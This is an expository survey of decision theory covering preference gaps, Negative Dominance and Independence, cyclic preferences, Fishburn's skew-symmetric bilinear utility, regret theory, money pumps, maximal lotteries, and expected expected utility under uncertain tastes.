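The conflict remains even if she values the tenth apple less than the first, or dislikes uncertainty about how many she will get. Lederman replaces Unidimensional Expectations with two weaker conditions on outcomes that differ in only one fruit. One is that if she prefers x to y and y to z, some lottery over x and z is exactly as good as y. The other is that every lottery over such outcomes is exactly as good as some sure quantity, which lies between its best and worst outcomes unless she finds them all equally good. The same proof then works with uneven chances. He also proves versions that need no numerical quantities, so the problem extends to goods such as achievement and happiness.

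### The shape of the gaps

Converse Pareto is too strict to describe most people. A consumer who satisfied it would have a gap between keeping what she has and swapping one orange for a hundred apples. But the proof needs only the two gaps at the end, plus a preference for more of each fruit. A different consumer may accept any trade that gives her at least three of one fruit for each one of the other, but still be undecided at two for one. The proof then works unchanged.

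Lederman extends the result to any consumer who is undecided between two exchange rates, however close the rates are. When the higher rate is at most four times the lower, the even chances in the table do not produce two gaps, but suitable uneven chances do.

The conflict depends on the shape of the region of gaps. On a graph with apples gained on the horizontal axis and oranges gained on the vertical axis, this region contains every outcome that she cannot rank against (0, 0). A region is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This one is not convex, because it contains (4, −2) and (−2, 4) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). If it were convex, the average of any lottery over two outcomes in it would also be in it, so she could not prefer that average to (0, 0).

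A convex region could include trades in only one direction. Any line from a trade that gains apples and loses oranges to one that gains oranges and loses apples passes either through (0, 0) or through outcomes with more of both fruits or fewer of both, and she can rank all of those. So if she were undecided about giving up some oranges for apples, she could never be undecided about giving up apples for oranges. Lederman finds it extremely plausible that someone who can be undecided about one kind of trade can be undecided about the other.

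### Stronger principles about gaps

*On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) studies a related axiom, *Vagueness Sure Thing*. Suppose an agent has a gap between lotteries f₁ and g₁, and another between f₂ and g₂. According to the axiom, she must also have a gap between any mixture of f₁ and f₂ and the same mixture of g₁ and g₂.

Vagueness Sure Thing is stronger than Negative Dominance because it applies whenever the outcomes of the two lotteries can be paired so that she has a gap between the two in each pair. Negative Dominance applies only if she prefers no outcome of the first lottery to any outcome of the second. In Hare's case, let A be (3, −2), B be (−2, 3), A+ be (4, −2) and B+ be (−2, 4). She has a gap between A and B+, and between B and A+, so Vagueness Sure Thing forbids her to prefer an even chance of A+ or B+ to an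 even chance of A or B. Stochastic Dominance requires that preference, and Negative Dominance allows it.

Manzini and Mariotti noticed this conflict, but it cannot arise for the preferences their theorem describes. They represent each lottery by an interval of utilities, and an agent prefers one lottery to another only if its interval lies entirely above the other's. Suppose A+ lies above A, and B+ lies above B. If the top of A's interval is no higher than the top of B's, then B+ also lies above A. Otherwise, A+ also lies above B. So the agent can't have all the gaps in Hare's example. In *How vague can one be?* (2004), an earlier paper about leaving decisions open, Manzini and Mariotti described a similar axiom as less compelling than its counterpart for strict preference.

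Statewise Maximality is also stronger than Negative Dominance, and Lederman shows that it conflicts with Unidimensional Expectations even without Independence. Take two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Apple gamble | Lose 4 apples | Gain 4 apples |
| Orange gamble | Lose 2 oranges | Gain 4 oranges |

The apple gamble is worth nothing on average, and the orange gamble is worth one orange. By Unidimensional Expectations and transitivity, the consumer prefers the orange gamble. But Statewise Maximality implies that she may lack this preference if she has a gap between the two outcomes on heads and another between the two on tails. Negative Dominance doesn't imply this, because gaining four oranges is better than losing four apples.

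Even more strangely, Hare's deferentialism allows an agent to turn down a coin toss that gives her a hundred apples on heads and takes one from her on tails. She can evaluate the heads outcome with a utility function on which apples are nearly worthless, and the tails outcome with one on which they matter a great deal. Only apples are at stake, and she can rank any two quantities of apples, so the gaps in her preferences give her no reason to hesitate. Someone attracted to the idea that only outcomes matter therefore has reason to adopt Negative Dominance instead of a state-by-state principle.

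### A theory with less Independence

An agent who keeps Negative Dominance and still values each fruit linearly has to give up some of Independence. Lederman builds a theory for her in the setting of apples and oranges, assuming Pareto and its converse. The theory includes a principle he calls *Good Expectations*, under which she is indifferent between a lottery and its average if she can rank every pair of the lottery's possible outcomes. It also includes Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance in Russell's corrected form.

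Independence still holds in a restricted form called *Comparable Independence*. Mixing each of two lotteries with a third does not change how the two compare for her, provided that she can rank all the outcomes of all three against one another. This covers every choice in which only one fruit is at stake, and some choices involving both.

Lederman proves that the theory is consistent by constructing a ranking that contains only the preferences that follow from Good Expectations, Stochastic Dominance, Pareto and transitivity. If an agent can rank all of a lottery's outcomes, the best has at least the average quantity of each fruit and the worst has at most the average. So whenever she prefers one such lottery to another because it has a better average, she also prefers the best outcome of the first to the worst outcome of the second. When she prefers a lottery because of Stochastic Dominance,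 she also prefers at least one of its outcomes to an outcome of the other lottery, so neither principle leads to a violation of Negative Dominance.

The theory departs from the unanimity rule on the lottery over the two trades. Suppose the consumer's admissible utility functions include every way of assigning fixed positive values a and b to an apple and an orange:

| Lottery, with even chances | Expected utility relative to (0, 0) | Unanimity rule | Lederman's theory |
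|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) or (−2, −2) | a + b | Preferred to (0, 0) | Preferred to (0, 0) |
| (4, −2) or (−2, 4) | a + b | Preferred to (0, 0) | Gap with (0, 0) |

Good Expectations applies to the first lottery because she can rank (4, 4) against (−2, −2), but it doesn't apply to the second because she can't rank (4, −2) against (−2, 4).

Whether the unanimity rule violates Negative Dominance depends on which utility functions are admissible. If every utility function that respects Pareto is admissible, the rule prefers one lottery to another only when the first stochastically dominates the second, so Negative Dominance holds. But most of those functions do not value apples linearly. Lederman shows that if the consumer satisfies Unidimensional Expectations at all quantities, every admissible function must give each fruit a fixed value, and the rule always ranks lotteries by their averages.

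Two steps of the proof fail in Lederman's theory. The consumer is no longer indifferent between (0, 0) and the starting lottery, even though she is indifferent between (0, 0) and each of its halves. Nor is she indifferent between the improved lottery and the lottery over the two trades. Either failure would be enough to avoid the contradiction, and Lederman leaves open whether some version of the theory could restore the first step. He has also found no formula that would let her calculate the ranking from one or more utility functions.

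The usual justification for violating Independence does not apply to this consumer, who is neutral about risk. Many people who violate it in Allais's cases are protecting a guaranteed minimum, which mixing lotteries can take away. Defenders of risk aversion also usually claim only that it is permissible, so on their view a risk-neutral agent may satisfy Independence. Negative Dominance would require this consumer to violate it simply because her preferences have gaps. Lederman admits that he cannot explain why Independence should fail in this way, and he does not endorse his own theory.

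### Reasons from outcomes and reasons from features

Francis and Gustafsson reply with a job offer. An applicant can accept a plain compensation package or toss a fair coin for one of two others:

| | Salary | Vacation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain package | $160,000 | 35 days |
| Mystery package on heads | $100,000 | 55 days |
| Mystery package on tails | $200,000 | 5 days |

The mystery option averages 150,000 dollars and 30 days of vacation, so the plain package is better by 10,000 dollars and 5 days. If the applicant values money and vacation linearly, they argue, she would presumably prefer the plain package. Yet she may not prefer it to either of the other packages on its own, in which case her preference violates Negative Dominance.

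The claim qualified by "presumably" is the point in dispute. The applicant's preferences have the same structure as the fruit consumer's, and in Lederman's theory someone can value each good linearly and still have a gap between the plain package and the coin toss. The example adds a familiar choice in which violating Negative Dominance looks sensible. Francis and Gustafsson also explain why it might be sensible. In their view, every reason for preferring a gamble must come from some respect in which its outcomes are better, such as salary or vacation. They say Negative Dominance has an "overall-ranking fetish" because it requires the applicant to care whether one package is preferred overall, in addition to caring about the pay and days off that would make it preferred.

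They give a second example from population ethics, using a theory on which a higher quality of life makes an outcome better but a large difference in population size can make two outcomes incomparable. A lottery gives equal chances of a smaller or a larger population than a sure alternative. Neither outcome is better than the alternative overall, but the lottery has the same expected population size and guarantees a higher quality of life. This example may be more persuasive than the job offer example, since the advantage in quality does not depend on averaging.

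The two sides disagree about when to combine the features of an outcome. Francis and Gustafsson's applicant adds up the reasons about salary across both results of the coin toss, does the same for vacation, and only then considers the two together. She must hold that a reason still counts after it has failed to settle a comparison between two packages. She must also hold that 20 fewer days of vacation in one outcome can cancel 20 of the 30 extra days in the other, although she will never receive both packages.

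A defender of Negative Dominance must hold that the applicant should evaluate each package as a whole before taking the probabilities into account. On this view, if she has no preference between the plain package and either alternative, she has no advantages to add up. Totaling each feature separately can mislead when the value of one feature depends on another, as in Bales and colleagues' case of the suit and the vouchers. But if an extra day of vacation is worth the same at any salary, the defender needs another reason not to total the days separately. The defender also accepts such totals when only one feature varies, so they must explain why the totals no longer matter when a second feature varies too.

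Lederman, by contrast, asks those who keep Independence to explain why a person with preference gaps must prefer lotteries for a "global feature", one that belongs to the whole lottery and to none of its outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson answer that lower pay and fewer days off are features of particular packages. Those who, like Broome, explain apparent gaps in value as indeterminacy can give another answer. On any positive values for the fruits, at least one of the two trades is better than (0, 0), but it may be indeterminate which. If the lottery over them is better on every such valuation, the consumer can prefer it because it is determinately better. Lederman considers this a respectable reason, but says that people who think betterness itself has gaps cannot use it.

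Tarsney and colleagues think that rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural response for anyone who believes in such gaps, especially anyone who attributes the gaps to indeterminacy. Those who compare gambles state by state can't respond this way, because Statewise Maximality implies that an agent may lack the preferences that Negative Dominance forbids.

Repeating the lottery also makes the separate totals look more reasonable. If the consumer accepts the coin toss between the two trades a hundred times, she has about a 99.9 per cent chance of ending up with more apples and more oranges than she started with. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer the series to (0, 0), since nearly all of its likely outcomes are better. But it forbids her to prefer a single toss to (0, 0), so its defender must hold that a hundred tosses have an advantage that a single toss lacks.

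## Allowing preferences to run in cycles

Lederman's consumer gives up part of Independence to keep her preferences transitive, but some theorists would rather give up transitivity. An agent with gaps in her preferences can end up with cyclic preferences by comparing gambles state by state. Cycles can also arise without gaps, even for someone who ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst.

### Preferring the option more likely to do better

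Suppose someone can roll one of three dice and win the number of dollars it shows. Each die has three equally likely faces:

| Die | Faces | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Blue | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Green | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

Any two of the dice can land in nine equally likely ways. Red beats blue in five of them, because every red face beats 1, and 9 beats 6 and 8. Blue beats green in five, because 8 beats every green face, and 6 beats 3 and 5. Green beats red in five, because every green face beats 2, and 5 and 7 beat 4. Each of these wins has a probability of 5/9, so someone who prefers the die more likely to show the higher number prefers red to blue, blue to green and green to red. Someone who cares only about average winnings is indifferent among the three.

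Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, point out that this rule selects the option the agent is less likely to regret. It needs only a ranking of outcomes, not utilities. If that ranking has no cycle, the rule can produce one only when there are at least four outcomes. In their example, option A gives the third-best outcome for certain. Option B gives the best outcome with a probability of 40 per cent and otherwise the worst. Option C gives the second-best outcome with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise the worst. A beats B by 60 per cent to 40. B beats C by 40 per cent to 36, with a tie the rest of the time. C beats A by 60 per cent to 40.

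The obvious objection is that the rule doesn't account for how much better one result is than another. It ranks a 51 per cent chance of coming out a dollar ahead above a 49 per cent chance of coming out a million dollars ahead.

### Fishburn's utility for pairs

Peter Fishburn proposed a theory in 1982 that can take such differences into account. It assigns a number φ(x, y) to each pair of outcomes, instead of a utility to each outcome. The number is positive if the agent prefers x, negative if she prefers y, and zero if she is indifferent. To compare two lotteries p and q, she considers every pair of outcomes they could give her and weights each pair by its probability:

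φ(p, q) = the sum, over all x and y, of p(x) × q(y) × φ(x, y).

She prefers p if the sum is positive. The theory is called *skew-symmetric bilinear utility*. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y), and "bilinear" means that mixing lotteries averages the sums in the same proportions.

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), since the sum is then EU(p) − EU(q). If φ is instead 1 when x is better, −1 when y is better and 0 for a tie, the sum is the chance that p does better minus the chance that q does. Comparing red with blue gives 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9, and the other two comparisons in the cycle give the same value.

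Brandl and Brandt prove that an agent's preferences fit this formula exactly when they meet three conditions:

- Continuity: a small enough change to either lottery does not overturn a preference.
- Convexity: if she prefers each of two lotteries to a third, she also prefers any mixture of the two to the third. The same holds if she disprefers both, or finds both at least as good or at most as good.
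- Symmetry: suppose she is indifferent between q and an even mixture of p and r, and between some other mixture of p and r and an even mixture of p and q. If p and r trade places in that other mixture, she must be indifferent between it and an even mixture of r and q.

The idea behind symmetry is that a person prefers p to q exactly as strongly as she disprefers q to p. Fishburn, whose own axioms differed slightly, was unsure whether this was a testable claim or something closer to a convention.

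These conditions include neither transitivity nor Independence. Adding Independence brings back expected utility, so Fishburn's agent can have a cycle only if she violates Independence. With the dice, for example, she prefers red to blue. If we mix each of them evenly with green, the mixtures pair red with blue, red with green, green with blue, or green with green, with equal probability. The average of the four values is (1/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 + 0)/4 = −1/36, so she prefers the mixture containing blue.

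### Regret

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory, also from 1982, suggests a possible source of such preferences. A person who learns that another option would have turned out better may feel regret, a loss beyond the money itself. David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, published the same year, describes someone willing to give up some financial return to avoid this feeling.

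In regret theory, the agent compares two gambles by what each would give her in the same state, and large differences count for more than their size. Suppose she squares each difference, keeps its sign, and adds up the results over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | $20 | $10 | $0 |
| Second gamble | $10 | $0 | $20 |
| Third gamble | $0 | $20 | $10 |

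Choosing the first gamble over the second gains her 10 dollars in each of two states and loses her 20 in the other. Squared, with their signs kept, these differences total 100 + 100 − 400 = −200, so she prefers the second gamble. By the same arithmetic, she prefers the third to the second and the first to the third. Someone who prefers whichever gamble is more likely to do better also has a cycle here, but in the opposite direction, because the first gamble beats the second in two states out of three.

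All three gambles are the same lottery, so an agent who follows regret theory can't ignore which outcome occurs in which state. Brandl and Brandt note that regret theory coincides with Fishburn's theory when the two options depend on independent events, as the dice do. Regret does not have to produce a cycle in such cases. For example, an agent who squares the differences between the numbers on the dice prefers red to green, green to blue and red to blue.

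A defender of transitivity can say that regret is part of the outcome. Winning 10 dollars when the alternative would have paid 20 is then a different outcome from winning 10 dollars when it would have paid nothing. This makes the second gamble's outcomes depend on whether the agent compares it with the first gamble or the third, so her preferences need not form a cycle. But the defender can't then criticise her choices for being intransitive.

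### An unbeaten lottery for every cycle

An agent whose preferences among the dice form a cycle has no unbeaten option if she must name one die, but she has one if she may randomize among them. Suppose she picks red, blue and green with probabilities r, b and g. Green beats red and red beats blue, so this mixture's advantage over red is (g − b)/9. Its advantages over blue and green are (r − g)/9 and (b − r)/9. The mixture is unbeaten only if none of these is negative, which requires g ≥ b, r ≥ g and b ≥ r, so each probability must be one third. The resulting lottery gives every number from 1 to 9 an equal chance. It ties with each die, and so with every mixture of them.

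If an agent follows Fishburn's theory and may randomise, any finite set of options has an unbeaten lottery. Suppose two players each choose a mixture, p and q, and the second pays φ(p, q) to the first. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, there is an amount v such that the first player can guarantee receiving at least v and the second can guarantee paying no more than v. Because φ is skew-symmetric, the players are in the same position, so v is zero. The first player therefore has a mixture p for which φ(p, q) is at least zero whatever q is, which means that no available lottery is preferred to p. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) credit this argument to Fishburn (1984) in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*.

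Hugo Sonnenschein had already shown in 1971 that continuity and convexity are enough to guarantee an unbeaten lottery, without symmetry. Brandl and Brandt add that choosing unbeaten lotteries is consistent from one menu to another. If an agent may choose a lottery from a large menu, she may still choose it after someone removes other options. If she may choose it from each of two menus, she may choose it from the combined menu, including all the new mixtures. Conversely, they prove that any method of choice that is consistent in this sense (and meets some technical conditions) selects the unbeaten lotteries of some continuous and convex preferences, which may contain cycles. These results mean that an agent who can randomise can choose coherently without transitivity, which economists have often defended as necessary for coherent choice.

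However, being unbeaten is a weaker property than being best. When preferences are transitive and complete, any option that ties with an unbeaten option is also unbeaten. This can fail when preferences run in cycles. The even mixture of the dice is unbeaten and ties with red, but green beats red.

Becker and colleagues show how this can cause trouble when people have to share. In their example, three people will each receive one of three objects, a, b and c, by lottery. Two of them prefer a to b and b to c, and compare lotteries by which is more likely to give the better object. The third prefers b to a and a to c, but is indifferent between b and c. No lottery beats an even chance of b or c for her, but that lottery only ties with the others, including c for certain.

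Suppose she gets that lottery and each of the others gets a with probability one half, and b or c with probability one quarter each. Nobody envies anyone. But if she took c for certain, the others could each have an even chance of a or b. They would both prefer this and she would be indifferent to her own change, but she would then envy them. Becker and colleagues prove that no assignment for these three people is both efficient and envy-free, where efficiency means that no change would suit someone better without suiting anyone else worse. They also show that if efficiency requires only that no change would suit *everyone* better, an assignment with both properties always exists, even for people whose preferences violate both transitivity and Independence.

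### Cycles in group decisions

Brandl and Brandt developed their results mainly for groups, where cycles are hard to avoid. In their example, 100 delegates vote on ways of dividing a national budget. A majority prefers proposal A to B by a margin of 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10. A fourth proposal, D, does not affect the result. When three options form a cycle, the unbeaten mixture gives each a weight proportional to the margin between the other two. A and B therefore get one sixth each, and C gets two thirds.

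The delegates can blend the three proposals in these proportions instead of drawing lots. The blended budget gives 25 per cent of the money to education, about 27 per cent to transport, 30 per cent to health and about 18 per cent to the military. But treating blends of budgets like lotteries assumes that extra spending on a department does not bring diminishing returns, and that money for one department is not worth more when another is also well funded.

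Continuity, convexity and symmetry do not determine φ. Brandl and Brandt narrow it down by adding conditions that Kenneth Arrow imposed on group decisions in 1951. One is that the group follows any unanimous preference. Another is that its preferences over the lotteries on a given set of alternatives depend only on members' preferences over those lotteries. Arrow showed that if group preferences must also be transitive, only a dictatorship satisfies these conditions. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity, require the method to treat everyone equally, and want it to work for a wide range of individual preferences.

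With at least four alternatives, the conditions imply that each person compares lotteries by which is more likely to give the better outcome. With at least five, the only possible way to combine their preferences is to add up everyone's φ. This is a much better result for groups than Arrow's, but it gives a lone chooser little reason to compare lotteries this way, since the argument depends on combining people's preferences between two alternatives without considering the others. The result also excludes people who care how much better one outcome is than another.

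*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) derives unbeaten lotteries in voting from two other conditions. The first is that if two electorates separately choose the same lottery, they should also choose it when combined. The second is that adding near-copies of a candidate should not help or harm the other candidates. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes using such lotteries to align AI systems with many people's preferences.

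### Keeping Independence

Fishburn's agent gives up both transitivity and Independence. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) study agents who keep Independence but may lack any of the other conditions for expected utility. They show that such an agent's preferences always correspond to a collection of *coalitions*, each a set of utility functions. The agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every coalition contains at least one function that gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

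The car buyer who prefers whichever car is better on at least two of three features is an example. Her three coalitions are speed and safety, speed and beauty, and safety and beauty. (Each coalition also contains the weighted averages of its members, but these make no difference here.) Suppose she compares lotteries over cars by their average scores on each feature. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the differences between their average scores but never reverses them, so she satisfies Independence. Her preferences are also complete and continuous, yet she prefers the first car to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

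Each further condition restricts the coalitions. The results that involve continuity again assume a compact set of outcomes:

| Added to Independence | What the coalitions can be like |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two coalitions share a utility function |
| Continuity | The collection and each coalition in it are compact |
| Continuity and transitivity | Each coalition has one function, which gives the unanimity rule |
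| Continuity, completeness and no cycle of strict preferences | Some function belongs to every coalition |
| Continuity, completeness and transitive strict preference | There is only one coalition |
| Continuity, completeness and full transitivity | There is one coalition with one function, which gives expected utility |

Hara and colleagues could not find a usable description of what transitivity adds without continuity.

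An agent with a single coalition resembles one who follows the unanimity rule, except that she is indifferent between options the other agent cannot rank. Suppose her coalition contains one function that values money at face value and another that squares the amount in dollars. She is indifferent between 50 cents and an even chance of a dollar, and between that chance and 60 cents. But she prefers 60 cents to 50, so her indifference is intransitive, although her strict preferences are transitive.

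A cycle of strict preferences is harder to reconcile with Independence. Suppose the buyer prefers the first car to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Let M be a lottery that gives each car with a probability of one third. By Independence, she prefers any lottery made from M by moving one car's share of the probability to the car she prefers to it. There are three such lotteries, and an even mixture of them is M itself. If her preferences were convex, she would therefore have to prefer M to itself.

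So anyone with a cycle of strict preferences must violate Independence or convexity. Fishburn's agent violates Independence and always has an unbeaten lottery, while the car buyer violates convexity and has none. For example, she prefers chances of 40, 50 and 10 per cent of the three cars to equal chances, because this raises the average score from 1 to 1.3 for speed and from 1 to 1.1 for safety. For every other lottery over the three cars, there is likewise another that she prefers.

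An agent without strict cycles in her preferences never needs to randomise, provided her preferences are also complete and continuous and satisfy Independence. Hara and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, some sure outcome on her menu is at least as good as every lottery over the menu. But her preferences can still look odd. She may prefer a ticket with a high chance of a small prize to one with a low chance of a large prize, yet be willing to sell the first ticket for less than the second.

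### Rules that use only rankings

Ranking outcomes and ranking events by likelihood, without measuring the strength of preferences, isn't always enough to avoid cycles. *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 1997) considers an agent who prefers whichever gamble is more likely to do at least as well as the other. This rule can produce a cycle even with ordinary probabilities and a fixed ranking of outcomes. In a six-state example from the paper, each gamble beats the next with a probability of 5/9, and the last beats the first. If the payoffs are in dollars, the last gamble loses about $1.11 on average and the first gains about $8.89, but the rule ranks the last above the first.

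They then require strict preference to be transitive, along with several of Savage's axioms, and find that ordinary probabilities can no longer represent the agent's uncertainty. Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, describe such agents, assuming that a preference between two gambles depends only on which does better in each state, and that the agent ranks all sure outcomes, with at least three levels. If strict preference is transitive, exactly one event determines her choices. She prefers a gamble that does better in every state in that event, whatever happens in other states. If each gamble does better in some of the event's states, she strictly prefers neither. If her preferences among gambles are also complete and fully transitive, she decides by the most plausible state, and considers the next most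 plausible only to break a tie.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the problem with Savage's example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives either a six-egg omelette or nothing to eat. Breaking it into a cup first protects the other eggs but leaves a cup to wash. The cook can also throw the egg away. If the egg is even slightly more likely to be fresh than rotten, the best choice under the rule is to break it into the bowl, because that gives the best result when the egg is fresh. If it is more likely to be rotten, the best choice is to throw it away. Using the cup is never the best choice under the rule, however serious the risk of losing the whole omelette.

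Fargier and Perny's theorem applies to rules that compare gambles only with each other, state by state. Stochastic Dominance is also transitive and uses only rankings, but it avoids the result because it compares each gamble's chances of reaching fixed standards. But it leaves many pairs of gambles unranked. A purely ordinal rule can therefore allow cycles, leave many choices open or ignore all but a few states. The cook's problem suggests that the last is the worst.

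### The money pump

The standard objection to cyclic preferences is that others can exploit them. Suppose the agent owns the blue die. A trader offers her the red die in exchange for the blue die and a cent, then green for red and a cent, then blue for green and a cent. She prefers what she gets at every step, even after paying, and finishes with the blue die and three cents less.

Fishburn replied that the money pump "applies transitive thinking" to an intransitive world. This reply isn't convincing, because the objection doesn't depend on transitivity. She could have kept the blue die and her three cents, and she prefers that to what she ends up with.

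A better reply is that she can think ahead. If she makes the second trade, she knows she will also make the third and finish with blue, minus three cents. She prefers red minus one cent to that, so she stops after the first trade. But Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump in 2020 that works even against someone who reasons this way. Adapted to the dice, it has three stages:

1. She can pay a cent for red and stop, or go on.
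2. She can take blue for free and stop, or go on.
3. She can take either green or red for free.

At the last stage she would take green, which she prefers to red. She knows this, so at the second stage she would take blue, which she prefers to green. At the first stage she therefore expects to end up with either blue or red minus a cent, and she pays the cent to get red. She could have had red for nothing by continuing to the last stage and choosing it there.

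The best reply is to choose among whole plans at the start. The possible results are the red die for a cent, or the red, blue or green die for free. Red for free is better than red for a cent. She can also draw one of the three free dice at random, with equal probability, and follow the plan that leads to it. This mixture is unbeaten and also better than paying. The same method protects her from the first trader. She could draw at random whether to make no trades, one trade or two, which is unbeaten and better than making all three.

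Brandl and Brandt reply to the money pump in much the same way. They point out that it presents the agent's options in pairs and never offers her mixtures of them. If all the mixtures were available, they say, she could choose her unbeaten lottery and would have no reason to exchange it.

But the reply requires her to keep to her plan. If she draws red in the three-stage example, she must turn down green at the last stage, although she prefers it and could take it. Similarly, once she has drawn a die from an unbeaten mixture, she prefers another die to the one she holds. Critics can say that she then has to act against her own preferences to avoid losing money. Her defenders can answer that a preference between two dice is about what to choose when those are her only options, and that here she had more options from the start. This is a dispute about rational planning, and the minimax theorem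 does not settle whether she should still treat the earlier options as relevant once they are gone. The delegates avoid this difficulty because they adopt the blended budget itself instead of drawing one proposal from it. No other blend of the proposals ranks above it when everyone's φ is added up, although 55 of the 100 delegates would choose proposal B over it in a simple vote.

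## Treating unknown preferences like any other unknown fact

The theories so far revise the rules for ranking lotteries because the preferences themselves contain gaps or cycles. The man ordering dinner for his wife, who is running late, may not need any of these theories. If her preferences are complete and transitive, his only problem is that he doesn't know them, and decision theory already has a method for unknown facts. He can list the utility functions she might have, give each a probability, and order the dish with the highest expected utility.

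The functions on his list are *candidate* utility functions. Exactly one of them is true, whereas none of the admissible functions of an agent with a gap is. If the candidates u₁ to uₙ have probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the average for an option x is

EEU(x) = q₁u₁(x) + q₂u₂(x) + … + qₙuₙ(x).

When x is a lottery, each uᵢ(x) is already an expected utility, so the average is an *expected expected utility*. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she prefers the lamb and a 0.4 probability that she prefers the trout. He gives the dish she prefers a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. The average utility is then 0.6 for the lamb and 0.4 for the trout, so he orders the lamb. Boutilier (2003) examines the foundations of this method and notes that it is central to the theory of games with incomplete information and to several proposals for how computers could learn a user's preferences.

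### Finding out what one likes

People can be as unsure of their own tastes as they are of other facts. Herbert Simon wrote of an organism that "it does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". In the 1970s Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot developed a theory of such cases, called *adaptive utility*. The agent starts with probabilities for the utility functions she might have, and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as she tries things. Her true tastes stay the same while she learns about them.

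Houlding's *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008) gives the example of someone buying fruit for lunch who has eaten many apples but never a banana. If she will only ever buy one lunch, she can compare the average value of each fruit. Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to her, and a banana is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. The banana's average value is 0.5, so the apple is the better choice.

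The answer changes over two lunches. If utilities add up, two apples give her 1.2. Starting with a banana gives her 0.5 on average at the first lunch. At the second, she has another banana if she liked the first and an apple if she didn't, which averages 0.8 and brings the total to 1.3. So she should try the banana first, even though she expects to enjoy it less than an apple. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such exploration as "a form of investment that has a payoff in information".

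There is modest evidence that shoppers behave this way. Houlding describes Erdem and Keane's study of three years of detergent purchases in the United States. A model in which shoppers allowed for what they would learn from trying a brand did slightly better than one in which they always bought whatever looked best at the time. Houlding is less impressed by Cyert and DeGroot's suggestion that adaptive utility also explains the choices Allais described, because people would have to learn about their tastes merely by being offered two lotteries.

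### What a liking for open menus reveals

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, began with choices instead of probabilities over tastes. His agent first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. She finds every menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. She may also strictly prefer a menu with both lamb and trout to a menu with either alone, which would make no sense if she already knew which she would pick. Kreps also assumed that if adding certain items to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it does not improve that one either. With finitely many items, an agent who meets these conditions chooses menus as if she were uncertain about her future tastes and valued each menu by adding up the utility of its best item under each possible taste.

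If we weight each taste's utility by its probability, the lamb-only menu is worth 0.6, the trout-only menu 0.4 and the full menu 1. But she would choose the same menu whether the 0.4 came from a 40 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit or a 20 per cent chance of gaining 2. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard models of this kind cannot separate beliefs from tastes, and separates them by letting the choice of menu depend on objective states. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, also use the agent's later picks from the menu. If she picks trout 20 per cent of the time, and she foresaw this correctly, the 0.4 must have come from a 20 per cent chance of gaining 2.

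A person's preference for keeping options open does not show that she averages over her possible future tastes. Gorno and Natenzon prove in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that an extreme pessimist about her own future tastes could value menus in exactly the same way. Suppose she considers two possible tastes. Under the first, lamb is worth 0.6 and trout 1. Under the second, lamb is worth 1 and trout 0.4. If she values each menu by its worst case, the lamb-only menu is again worth 0.6, the trout-only menu 0.4 and the full menu 1.

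### Doubling one function

The difficulty of separating probability from strength of preference is also the main problem for expected expected utility. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so multiplying every number by two changes none of the preferences it represents. The husband could therefore have written down his wife's possible preferences in either of two ways:

| | Lamb | Trout |
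|---|---|---|
| First candidate (probability 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| Second candidate (probability 0.4) | 0 | 1 |
| Second candidate, doubled | 0 | 2 |

Lamb wins by 0.6 to 0.4 with the original numbers, but trout wins by 0.8 to 0.6 when the second candidate function is doubled. Both versions of that function rank every dish and every lottery over dishes identically, so no choice his wife could make among these options would show which version is right.

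Moving a function's zero point doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to both dishes. Only the relative size of the units matters. If lamb is better than trout by *a* on the first candidate, and trout is better than lamb by *b* on the second, he should order lamb when 0.6*a* > 0.4*b*, or equivalently when *b* < 1.5*a*. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives him a scale for each candidate separately, but doesn't determine the size of one scale's units relative to the other's.

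If he treats the exchange rate as one more unknown and averages over it, his choice depends on which unit he holds fixed. Suppose he thinks *b* is equally likely to be the same as *a* or two and a half times as large. If he measures everything in units of *a*, then *b* is worth 1.75 on average, and trout wins by 0.7 to 0.6. If he measures everything in units of *b*, then *a* is worth either 1 or 0.4, which averages 0.7, and lamb wins by 0.42 to 0.4. He still needs a way to choose the unit.

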